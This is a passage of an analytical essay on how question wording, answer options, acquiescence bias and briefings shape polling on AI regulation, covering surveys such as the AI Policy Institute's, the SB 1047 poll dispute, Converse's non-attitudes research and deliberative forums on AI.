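The way a pollster describes AI may affect people's answers more than the arguments that follow. Monmouth described it as "computers that can think for themselves," and only 9% of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities survey. Rethink Priorities also offered more answers between the extremes, which probably drew some people away from the middle answer, but the group suggests that Monmouth's description made people picture something frightening.

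Naming a specific danger can also increase worry. Early in its April experiment, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race and 46% about AI doing so. Anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be worried about it ending from any cause, so at least 23% of the sample gave inconsistent answers. Many AI policy questions mention bioweapons or cyberattacks, and those examples probably raise support for rules in the same way.

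### What else respondents could choose

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey produced much larger swings. Two of its questions described, in almost identical words, a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved they would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, 66% chose the standards and only 21% chose the ban, a difference of 42 points in support for the ban.

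This could happen without any voter changing their mind, as when Quinnipiac offered a slowdown alongside a stop. In the remaining pairing, standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, so voters as a group ranked standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. On these figures, at most 21% can have ranked the ban first and at most 8% no regulation, while at least 44% (78 plus 66 minus 100) must have preferred standards to both.

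YouGov found that wording had little effect and the AI Policy Institute found that it had a very large one because they changed different things. YouGov varied what people read about a pause, but always asked whether they supported or opposed it. The AI Policy Institute varied the alternative to the ban.

A headline reporting that 63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI would therefore be accurate but badly misleading. The institute interprets the 63% as opposition to leaving AI ungoverned, rather than support for a ban. Its executive director, Daniel Colson, drew a similar conclusion from an earlier poll, telling TIME in 2024 that voters wanted "some third way" between stopping AI and giving the industry free rein.

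The questions did favor the standards option, though. The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but the AI Policy Institute's topline shows no objection to the standards in any of these pairings. Voters read that standards would help keep people from using AI to build bioweapons and keep AI from evading human control, but not that standards might raise prices or delay useful products. The description of "no regulation" mentioned no benefits, only that users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity. A fuller description of the standards' drawbacks would probably have narrowed both of that option's wins, although its 45-point lead over the ban could shrink a lot without disappearing.

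The institute used the same design for data centers. Voters chose a ban on new data centers in their community over data centers with no AI-specific rules, by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to follow safety rules, support for the ban fell 19 points to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centers. That drop was less than half the drop in support for banning more powerful AI. Many opponents had no reason to switch, because rules for AI models don't reduce a data center's noise or its effect on electricity bills.

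### Eight versions of oversight

The institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings. The party figures in its topline are more informative than the overall range.

| What voters chose or supported | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, over no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| A bill in Congress requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
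| More safety review, over helping companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, over light-touch oversight | 68% | 76% | 64% |
| Required review, over voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| A formal review that White House officials are considering | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Government-led standards, over company-led standards | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| Testing by government experts, which the federal government has begun | 59% | 56% | 65% |

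The 19-point range overstates the effect of wording alone, because the questions differ in policy as much as in framing. A voter can reasonably support having companies test their own models under a new law but oppose having them hand the models to government experts, or the reverse.

The results by party suggest a wording effect. Democrats were at least as supportive as Republicans on every item except the two that presented oversight as something the current administration was doing or considering. Support for testing by the federal government was 16 points lower than support for the bill in Congress among Democrats, but only seven points lower among Republicans. With about 350 people in each party, the margin of error on a single party's figure is around 5 points or more, so small differences mean little, but a 16-point gap is hard to attribute to sampling error alone. Some Democrats seem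 to have been reacting to the Trump administration's involvement.

The institute says it used split samples to test some of the framings. But the topline lists no separate groups for these eight, so the same people probably answered all of them, one after another. People who have just endorsed a safety review may want their next answer to be consistent with it. That would make opinion look steadier across framings than it is.

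### The tendency to agree

Some acquiescence bias comes from politeness, some from having no opinion, and some from rushing through the survey for the reward. Pollsters can measure the bias by giving a statement to a random half of the sample and its exact opposite to the other half. Without the bias, the share agreeing with the statement should match the share disagreeing with its opposite.

**A hypothetical example.** Suppose half of a sample reads "AI companies should pause development," and 70% agree. The other half reads "AI companies should not pause development," and 50% disagree. Both the 70% and the 50% are people who favor a pause, but agreeing was the easy answer in the first group and disagreeing was the harder one in the second. The best estimate of support is the average:

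(70 + 50) / 2 = 60%

Half the gap between the two figures estimates how far the bias moved each of them:

(70 − 50) / 2 = 10 points

Averaging works only if the tendency to agree is equally strong for both statements and the statements are opposites. A pollster using only the first statement would have reported 70%, and one using only the second, 50%.

The reversed question in the 2023 AIMS survey allows a rough version of the same correction. Support for regulation that slows AI was 71% in one form and at most 63% in the other, for an average of 67%. The bias therefore added about four points to the published figure, too few to account for the majority.

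Nobody can make this correction for the AI Policy Institute's most popular results, because the institute didn't test reversed versions of the statements. In its June 2026 poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch," 84% that Congress should address a serious risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. The institute also bought its sample through Cint, an open marketplace for online respondents, where acquiescence tends to be stronger than on carefully managed panels. It gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks but didn't remove them.

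Even so, the bias is unlikely to have created these majorities. If the statement and its opposite had produced results 15 points apart, the correction would lower all three figures by about 7.5 points, to between 74% and 79%.

A bigger weakness is that respondents didn't have to weigh any drawbacks before agreeing. An off switch sounds sensible until someone explains who would control it or what would happen to a hospital that relied on the system. The statement about Congress also combined two claims, that losing control is a serious risk and that Congress should deal with it, so respondents had no way to accept only one.

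People who agree with a statement like the one on AI smarter than humans may be committing to little. That statement describes a ban that ends when developers can demonstrate control, and 82% agreed with it. But 66% of the same sample rejected a temporary ban on more powerful AI when they could choose standards instead, so at least 48% gave both answers. The two answers don't necessarily conflict, because a model can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. Still, anyone who cites the 82% as support for halting frontier development should also cite the 66%.

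Statements in favor of AI attract agreement too. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters quotations from five public figures without naming them. Forty-four percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man." But 35% agreed and 21% disagreed with a call by the White House adviser David Sacks to help American AI companies win by clearing away red tape. A passage on scientific progress by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did slightly better (38% to 18%). Even the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation drew slightly more agreement than disagreement (32% to 31%).

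These figures don't prove acquiescence, because the people who agreed with Hawley may not be the same people who agreed with Sacks. But an industry lobbyist could easily use them to report that more voters agree than disagree with cutting red tape for AI, even though large majorities tell other pollsters they want more rules. Comparing agreement across the quotations is more useful. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, nearly twice as many as agreed with Andreessen.

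### Speed, safety and China

Pollsters can avoid acquiescence by making people choose between two options, but then the options have to be equally attractive, and in many questions about the speed of AI they aren't.

| Poll | The cautious answer | The other answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | Advance rapidly, despite errors | 77%–23% |
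| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the country | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%–20% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Put protecting the public interest first | Put promoting innovation first | 80%–19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Review advanced models for serious risks | Help American companies develop AI quickly | 69%–19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50%–23% |
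| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation is, because a country like China might take the lead | 43%–33% |

The Axios Harris question, as reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, has the most lopsided wording. In the cautious option, companies would get AI right, while the fast option came with mistakes and no stated benefit. Surprisingly, 23% still chose the fast option. The responses show that most people would accept some delay in return for better products, but they are very little evidence of whether people want less AI development overall.

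In December 2025, Fox News gave voters a much stronger reason to favor speed, which was staying ahead of countries like China. Balara reports that 8 in 10 still favored a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly. So mentioning China doesn't by itself make Americans want to hurry. But "careful" sounds appealing, and careful development has no obvious downside. Voters didn't have to say how much of a lead they would give up, or whether they would still want caution if China overtook the United States.

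Support for caution falls when the question proposes a more specific policy. In the 2024 poll that TIME reported, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could choose it on national security grounds alone. When the same poll asked whether the United States should use its lead to stop every country from building powerful AI, support was 50%. When Napolitan asked about strict regulation and linked it to a Chinese lead, the two sides were ten points apart. The polls differ in other ways too, but the pattern makes sense because people find it easier to support carefulness than a particular rule that might have drawbacks.

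China can also be an argument for restrictions. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's advantage, while 17% preferred giving developers the freedom to innovate. Sixty-four percent supported limits on sharing AI with countries like China and Russia. But when the institute asked about shared international safety standards and mentioned opponents' argument that China would continue without restrictions, 55% were in favor and 26% were opposed. That was the lowest support and the highest opposition for any proposal the poll asked voters to support or oppose. Voters who worry about China may therefore back security rules for American companies but reject an agreement they suspect China wouldn't follow.

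Which age group appears more cautious can depend on the alternative offered. Younger voters were more cautious than older ones when Fox News set caution against staying ahead of China. But when the alternative was promoting innovation, in May 2026, Balara reports that 88% of voters 65 and over chose to protect the public interest, compared with 66% of those under 30. Competition with China may appeal more to older voters and innovation more to younger ones.

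### The battle of the polls over SB 1047

In 2024, rival polls on a California AI bill appeared to show both a large majority for it and a clear lead against it. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the largest AI models write safety plans to prevent disasters. According to The American Prospect, it would have applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, which was more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety if the developer had ignored its own safety plan or written one that fell short of the industry's best practices.

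| Poll in 2024 | Who commissioned or ran it | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill | n/a | 77% | n/a |
| July 9 | AI Policy Institute | For and against | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AI Policy Institute | n/a | 65% | 25% |
| August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce | Against only | 28% | 46% |
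| Late August | AI Policy Institute | For and against | 70% | n/a |
| September 11–13 (national) | Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill | n/a | 80% | n/a |
| September 13–14 | AI Policy Institute with a critic of such regulation | For and against, agreed by both | 62% | 25% |

The Chamber of Commerce released its poll just before the final votes in the legislature. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording. Likely voters first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new state agency, that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following orders from "state bureaucrats," and that companies might leave California. The question didn't mention safety tests, disasters or any argument for the bill.

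Wiener called it a manipulative "push poll," one that tries to change opinions instead of measuring them, and said it described a bill nobody was proposing. A Chamber spokeswoman replied that the wording came directly from the bill and pointed to its financial penalties. The penalties were real, but most people wouldn't call a company that spends more than $100 million training a single model a small startup. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists several provisions that opponents had misdescribed, including the range of developers covered.

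Even after that description, only 46% opposed the bill, while 28% supported it. The poll is a reasonable test of how an attack advertisement might perform, but a poor measure of what Californians thought of SB 1047.

The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) was much fairer. It described the safety tests and the liability for catastrophic harm, then gave the supporters' case and an opposing case that mentioned red tape, departing companies and damage to small and open-source developers. Fifty-nine percent supported the bill and 20% opposed it. Later in the same survey, only 47% wanted their legislators to vote for it, but the share who wanted a vote against was also lower, at 15%, because more people said they weren't sure. People were less willing to tell a legislator what to do, but no less favorable to the bill. Among those with an opinion, support was 75% on the first question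 and 76% on the second.

The institute's August poll, published as *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, found 65% in favor and 25% against. Critics could still object that an organization campaigning for AI regulation had written the questions, so the institute wrote those for its September poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI.

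The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* prints the wording that the poll's collaborators agreed on. The question described the bill's audits, new state board and lawsuits. It gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI, and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Among 1,018 likely voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

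Among people who had an opinion, support fell from 75% in July to 71% in the joint poll, a difference that chance could easily produce. The main result therefore changed little when a skeptic helped with the wording, which suggests that the institute's earlier question hadn't tilted the answer much. The joint poll is the best of the seven because each side could remove wording it thought unfair.

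The results were closer on its later questions. After more arguments, 54% agreed with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people and organizations on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%. Most of the decline was among Democrats. At the start, 68% of them supported the bill, and at the end 50% sided with its supporters. The list of opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former House speaker, while the supporters included Elon Musk. Among Republicans, support fell only six points, from 53% to 47%.

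The highest figure comes from Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), which reports that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. Most of those voters lived outside California, so the state's jobs and tax revenue were not at stake for them. Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September.

### Was the Blue Rose survey propaganda?

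Opponents of regulation have also accused pollsters of bias. In 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, attacked a report by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests political messages for Democrats. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* accused Blue Rose of offering respondents false choices, priming them with loaded language, highlighting the most alarming results and presenting campaign research as a neutral study of public opinion.

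The complaint about false choices has some merit. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 58% wanted the government to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits. Only 20% preferred incentives to keep American companies ahead of the world, even if that lets them profit "while eliminating jobs in the US." ITIF objects that the question treats workers' gains as companies' losses and ignores the possibility that more productive technology could benefit both, so respondents who believed that had no good answer to give. However, Blue Rose gave each option a drawback, while the only drawback Axios Harris gave its cautious option was slower progress.

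ITIF's complaint about priming is weaker. ITIF says Blue Rose introduced the idea of an economy "rigged for the elite" before measuring people's views, then treated 64% agreement as confirmation. But the 64% came from a two-sided question in which 26% chose the opposite view, that America is mostly fair to people who work hard. Blue Rose asked it in December 2025, in a different survey from its AI questions of early 2026. The language may influence people who read the report, but it could have influenced answers to the AI questions only if Blue Rose repeated it in that survey.

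ITIF accuses the report of selective presentation, saying it led with the 69% who thought smarter-than-human AI would be mostly harmful and buried a finding that Americans were almost evenly split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Both figures appear on the same slide, under a title that begins by saying Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI." ITIF doesn't mention another result on that slide: when Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society instead of its future development, only 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic. ITIF calls the 44% to 41% split the "actual public sentiment," but there is no reason to treat the wording of that question as the true one.

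ITIF is right about the purpose of the research. The final slide shows how much different videos increase support for Democrats, and the sample script on it includes the claim that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says the figure has no credible basis, and Blue Rose gives no source for it. That is a good reason to distrust the script and to check the wording of all the other questions before using the results.

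Some of the questions pass that check. Blue Rose asked how people felt about the pace of AI's advance, without presenting any arguments. Fifty-seven percent said too fast, 26% said about right, 2% said too slow and 15% weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, 67% said too fast, well within the range of 60% to 75% that Fox News, Pew, YouGov and AP-NORC found in 2026. However, the report's opening summary says that 57% of Americans think "the world is moving too fast for them to keep up." If that is the same result, Blue Rose misreported the answer to a fair question.

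## Do opinions hold up when people hear both sides?

Few people have had to form an opinion about frontier AI before a pollster asks for one. If many of their answers are non-attitudes, made up on the spot, majority support for safety tests or a pause might disappear once people heard opposing arguments.

### Philip Converse's evidence

The American political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for non-attitudes in 1964. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same questions several times between 1956 and 1960, about issues such as school desegregation, foreign aid and federal housing. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. Tossing a coin would have produced 10 in 20. Converse judged from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side twice.

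Converse also found that people's first and second answers predicted their third answers equally well. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their second answers should have been the better predictor. He concluded that the public contained one group with fixed opinions and another that answered at random. This model fitted almost perfectly on whether government or private business should provide housing and electricity, and somewhat less well on other issues.

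The model also gives a rough size for each group. If a share *s* of people have fixed opinions and everyone else picks one of two sides at random, then

s + (1 − s) / 2 = 13/20, so s = 0.30

and about 70% of the public had no real opinion on a typical issue.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply that used the same interviews, disputed the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans held true attitudes. It argued that answers can vary over time without being random. Someone who only slightly favors a policy may support it one year and oppose it another. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) describes a later theory in which people answer from whatever considerations come to mind most easily. On that theory, an unstable answer can reflect real but conflicting thoughts.

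Converse found that opinions are least stable on subjects remote from daily life, and rules for frontier models are very remote from most people's lives. If he was right, many people should switch sides when pollsters ask them again, and majorities should shrink when people hear a good opposing argument.

There is little evidence on how often individuals change their minds. Most respondents to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey had also answered in the winter, but the topline gives totals for each wave, which can stay level while many people move in opposite directions. Researchers have done more to test how arguments affect opinions.

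### The University of Maryland surveys

In surveys by the university's Program for Public Consultation, respondents read a briefing and rate arguments for and against a proposal before deciding whether they favor it. Experts from each side review the material beforehand, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

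The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prints the questionnaire that 1,202 adults answered between July 30 and August 7, 2025. Its first proposal covers AI programs that make decisions with a significant impact on people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. The government or an independent tester would check each program for lawfulness, security and bias, and only programs that passed could go into general use. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, all of which the organization had also used in a February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters.

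| Argument about testing before use | Side | Convincing, 2024 | Convincing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with new drugs | For | 86% | 83% |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | For | 84% | 84% |
| AI errors led states to accuse thousands of people of fraud wrongly | For | 87% | 84% |
| Health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | For | 87% | 82% |
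| AI treats some groups worse than others | For | 81% | 77% |
| Caution will raise costs and hurt innovation | Against | 51% | 60% |
| Industry can set and run tests faster than government | Against | 59% | 64% |
| Existing liability laws are enough | Against | 56% | 62% |
| The market will punish companies that harm customers | Against | 49% | 59% |
| Officials could build their own bias into the tests | Against | 66% | 69% |

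In 2025, 59% to 69% of respondents found each opposing argument convincing, and 77% to 84% found each supporting argument convincing. Seventy-nine percent then favored the tests and 20% opposed them. The Program for Public Consultation's 2024 survey found 81% in favor, and the two-point drop is within the margin of error for the change, about 3.5 points.

At least 49% of the 2025 sample (69 minus 20) must have accepted the argument about biased officials and favored the tests anyway. These respondents seem to have weighed the drawback and decided to tolerate it, but people may also readily call any well-written paragraph "convincing." The two sides differ more clearly in their "very convincing" ratings, which ranged from 33% to 47% for the supporting arguments and from 19% to 25% for the opposing ones.

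The opposing arguments were rated almost seven points higher on average in 2025 than in 2024, but support for the tests barely changed. Differences between the samples may explain the higher ratings, since one covered registered voters and the other all adults, and different companies supplied them. Support for a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision fell from 81% to 74%, so answers can change between surveys that use this format.

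Converse's model puts a limit on how many of these answers could have been random. If people without an opinion had split evenly, half of them would have opposed the tests. Only 20% of the sample did, so at most 40% can have been answering at random, well below the 70% in his typical case. Such answers would also have hidden support rather than inflated it. If 30% had tossed a coin, support among everyone else would be

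(0.79 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.91, or 91%

People without an opinion may tend to say yes, though. If all of that 30% had said yes, support among the rest would be 70%. But then support should have been highest among those who knew least, and it wasn't. It was 75% among people with a high school education or less and 93% among those with a postgraduate degree. Half of independents had heard little or nothing about concerns over AI, and their support was the lowest of any political group, at 63%.

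The surveys have weaknesses too. They can't show how much the arguments changed people's minds, because nobody asked respondents for their opinion before the briefing and no comparison group answered without the briefing. Two of the supporting arguments described people whom AI had already harmed, while the opposing arguments were general. The final choice between "favor" and "oppose" also makes opinion look firmer than it is. On a scale from 0 to 10, only 70% rated the proposal above 5, the "just tolerable" midpoint.

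The 2025 sample also came from opt-in panels, including Cint. The program removed people who rushed or who claimed to have won an Olympic gold medal or obtained a license to operate a submarine in the past week. These checks catch people who click at random more easily than people who tend to agree with what they're asked.

The proposal would require tests for software used in decisions such as whether to grant a bank loan, so a frontier model might not need one unless somebody used it that way. Supporters of the tests had read about evictions and denied medical claims, and they might judge a rule against rarer, less familiar dangers differently.

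The 2024 survey did ask about something closer to frontier AI. Respondents read that some experts feared "large-scale AI programs" could escape human control, while others thought those fears unrealistic. They then considered a treaty under which an international agency would inspect such programs and check that people could always shut them down. Eighty-five percent found the argument for the treaty convincing, and 58% found the argument against it convincing. Seventy-seven percent wanted the United States to work toward the treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

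Respondents heard an argument against the treaty based on national sovereignty and intrusive inspections, but not that China might refuse to join. When the AI Policy Institute mentioned that objection in 2026, support for shared international standards was only 55%. The two proposals differed, but respondents may not have heard the most damaging objection to the treaty, which 77% supported. The 2025 survey did not include the treaty.

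Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) asked again about regulating large-scale AI programs, and about two-thirds or more of both parties were in favor in nearly all of the competitive states and districts surveyed. Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the researchers chose questions that had already won support from both parties in their briefed surveys, which makes the agreement less surprising. With over 100 policy questions to cover, they almost certainly didn't repeat all the original arguments, so the results suggest that support for these rules doesn't depend on a long briefing.

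### Juries, assemblies and deliberative polls

People spend about 20 minutes on an issue in a survey, but they can spend days on it in a citizens' jury or assembly. Organizers recruit a small, varied group, let them hear from experts, and then ask for recommendations. In a deliberative poll, participants also fill in the same questionnaire before and after, so the organizers can measure any change in their opinions.

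| Event | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, October 2023 | 40 US residents | AI that uses health records, face images and other personal data |
| People's Panel on AI, autumn 2023 | 11 people from across England | AI in general, during the British government's AI safety summit |
| Meta Community Forum, results in 2024 | 1,545 people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain | How chatbots should behave |
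| National Deliberation on AI Policies, October 2025 | 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Algorithms that make decisions about people |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | AI agents |

The People's Panel came closest to addressing the dispute over frontier models. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports seven recommendations, including a global governing body for AI and something like a flight recorder for AI models, whose contents the developer would share when things went wrong. The members welcomed the summit's attention to safety and wanted to hear more about practical defenses against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. They also wanted more attention to harms that AI was already causing, particularly through social media.

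None of the seven recommendations was for a pause. A panel of eleven is too small to show how many Britons would back one after a week of study, and its members made their recommendations together, so there is no count of individual opinions. Several of the recommendations asked for citizens to have a greater role in decisions about AI, which is unsurprising because the panel's organizers promote that. The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) also reports a call for a standing citizens' assembly on AI, made at a meeting whose 99 participants came from different sectors and were not a random group of citizens. In dialogues on public services that ai@cam and its partners held in Cambridge and Liverpool in September 2024, participants wanted independent regulators with enough power to influence how AI is used.

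The American assembly recruited its members at random and met by video for eight days, with testimony from eight computer scientists and ethicists. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, reports that most participants wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to determine who was responsible when AI caused harm. They also saw benefits, such as in medical diagnosis. By the end, nearly all felt able to explain to someone else what AI is, which is evidence that ordinary people can form a view on the subject. Zhang gives no figures for how views changed. Brookings describes the assembly as the country's first national deliberation on AI. It covered particular uses of AI rather than the race to build more powerful models.

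In the Meta forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found some large, statistically significant shifts in opinion after discussion. For example, people who had never used chatbots were at first much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive. The gaps between users and non-users generally narrowed as each group moved toward the other, so some of the original disagreement came from differences in experience and could be reduced by discussion. If opinions on frontier AI are similar, ordinary polls may overstate how settled they are, though the polls may still identify the majority view correctly.

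The October 2025 event had the best design for measuring such effects, because separate control groups answered without taking part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* gives 273 people in the national control group. If the organizers compared only the two groups' final answers, the margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √( 0.25 / 202 + 0.25 / 273 ) = 0.091, or about 9 points

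so a shift of five points could easily go unnoticed. Comparing each person's own answers before and after would be more precise. The deliberation dealt with a Colorado law on predictive algorithms and left out generative AI, so it has the same limits as the Maryland surveys as evidence about frontier models.

AI companies have been involved in several of these exercises. Meta worked on the chatbot forum, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Meta and Microsoft among six companies in the forum on agents. In 2023, OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience" for a public exercise on which AI risks matter most, described in Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*. Companies can learn a lot from such events about how people want their products to behave, but they have less reason to ask participants whether they should stop building more powerful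 ones.

### Information from one side only

Researchers can also test an opinion by giving people information from one side and measuring how much their views change. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text on how AI could help the environment, a text on AI's energy use and emissions, or nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

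People who read nothing gave an average score of about 9. The favorable text raised the score by 21 points, and the unfavorable one lowered it by 29, from mildly positive to negative. An opinion that changes direction after a few sentences is close to what Converse described. The same texts had much less effect on support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which averaged 42 without any text on another scale from −100 to 100. The unfavorable text raised support by 5 points, and the favorable one lowered it by 4, which could be chance.

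The texts therefore easily changed people's beliefs about a fact but hardly changed their support for the policy. This fits the Maryland results, where opposing arguments persuaded people without turning them against regulation. But it may only mean that people reflexively want companies to follow rules, whether or not AI is involved. The experiment also concerned pollution rather than safety, and it measured opinion right after people read the text. People who read any of the texts rated themselves as less well informed than those who read nothing, perhaps because a little information showed them how much they didn't know.

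Thinking about an issue can also make opinions more extreme. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, 2,243 Americans answered questions about immigration and tariffs, and some then explained their reasons to an AI interviewer. Those who did gave more extreme answers when asked the same questions again. Briefing survey respondents might have a similar effect on those who already lean one way, so opinions given after a briefing aren't necessarily truer than those given before it.

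### What people mean by "AI"

Even people with firm views on AI may not be thinking about frontier models. For the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers asked 250 people to define AI. Some described computation or programs that people design, some a machine that imitates human intelligence, and some a sentient, autonomous being. The researchers then showed everyone a one-sentence definition of AI as a way to find patterns in large amounts of data, and 21% said it had changed their understanding.

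That result suggests two fair-minded briefings could give people different impressions of the risk before they read any arguments, by defining AI differently. A loss of human control sounds far-fetched if AI is defined in terms of patterns in data, but likely if it is defined, in Monmouth's words, as "computers that can think for themselves."

In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter Second Raven, 500 American adults answered a standard question about whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Fifty percent agreed that they do, and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing as they answered. Most had been thinking of tools like ChatGPT, though some had pictured search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic.

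The answers also varied with whose benefits people had considered. Among those who thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concludes that the frame determined the answer, but the frames weren't assigned at random, and people who already worried about AI may have been quicker to mention society. The results still show how one percentage can combine judgments about a useful product with judgments about a social change. Questions about frontier development concern the social change, but most respondents hadn't considered effects on society.

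Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) did not give respondents a list of answers to choose from. Between March 23 and April 3, 2026, the firm played questions to 1,087 adults, recorded their spoken replies and sorted the replies into categories. The largest group, at 33%, was "concerned but mixed." A lack of regulation was among the most common worries, along with job losses and misinformation, and a few people remarked that even those building AI don't seem to feel in control of it. The people who mentioned regulation did so unprompted and were not just agreeing with a pollster, so the survey is some of the better evidence that the demand for rules is real.

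People had less developed opinions on other subjects. Most people had little to say about particular AI companies because they couldn't tell them apart. Their reactions to the chatbot Grok depended mainly on how they felt about its owner, Elon Musk. Similarly, Converse found that in the 1950s Americans' feelings about visible groups, such as the political parties, were much more stable than their opinions on policy.

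When Slingshot asked about AI in war in general, most respondents were opposed, but a plurality supported the military's use of AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran. The firm attributes this to the difference between abstract and specific questions, but the general question wasn't very abstract. It began by explaining that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and had lost government business as a result. Either way, many people evidently had no fixed position on military AI to apply to both questions.

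Diffusion argues that the British public "has already made up its mind on AI," citing strong views that are broadly consistent across demographic groups. But consistency across groups doesn't show that individuals' opinions are stable, and people can feel strongly about AI in general without having decided what the government should do about frontier models. Asking the same people the same questions a year later would give better evidence.

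### Informed opinion on a pause

None of the Maryland proposals was for a pause or a ban on superintelligence, and the deliberative events covered other subjects. Bryson Gillette's respondents rated benefits and risks before answering about a pause, but an advocacy group sponsored that survey. YouGov's small 2023 experiment was a mild test because it used only a sentence of criticism, and it asked about a six-month pause, which is a much smaller step than an indefinite one.

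A pause would probably be easier to argue against than a safety test. It would delay benefits that people want, other countries might ignore it, and somebody would have to decide when it ended. Supporters could reply, for instance, that governments could negotiate a joint pause and inspect large data centers. Hearing both cases could move opinion either way. Support for a pause might also depend heavily on which other policies the briefing described, as support for a ban did in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

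Pollsters could test this with existing methods. Advocates and opponents of a pause could agree on a briefing, as the two sides did for the last SB 1047 poll, and a pollster could show it to half of a random sample before asking everyone the same question. With about 770 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 5 points, though weighting could increase it. The pollster could interview the same people again some months later, as Converse did, to see how many had switched sides. Annenberg already returns to most of its respondents, so it could count the switches on its existing AI questions without running another survey.

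## How much does AI matter to voters compared with other issues?

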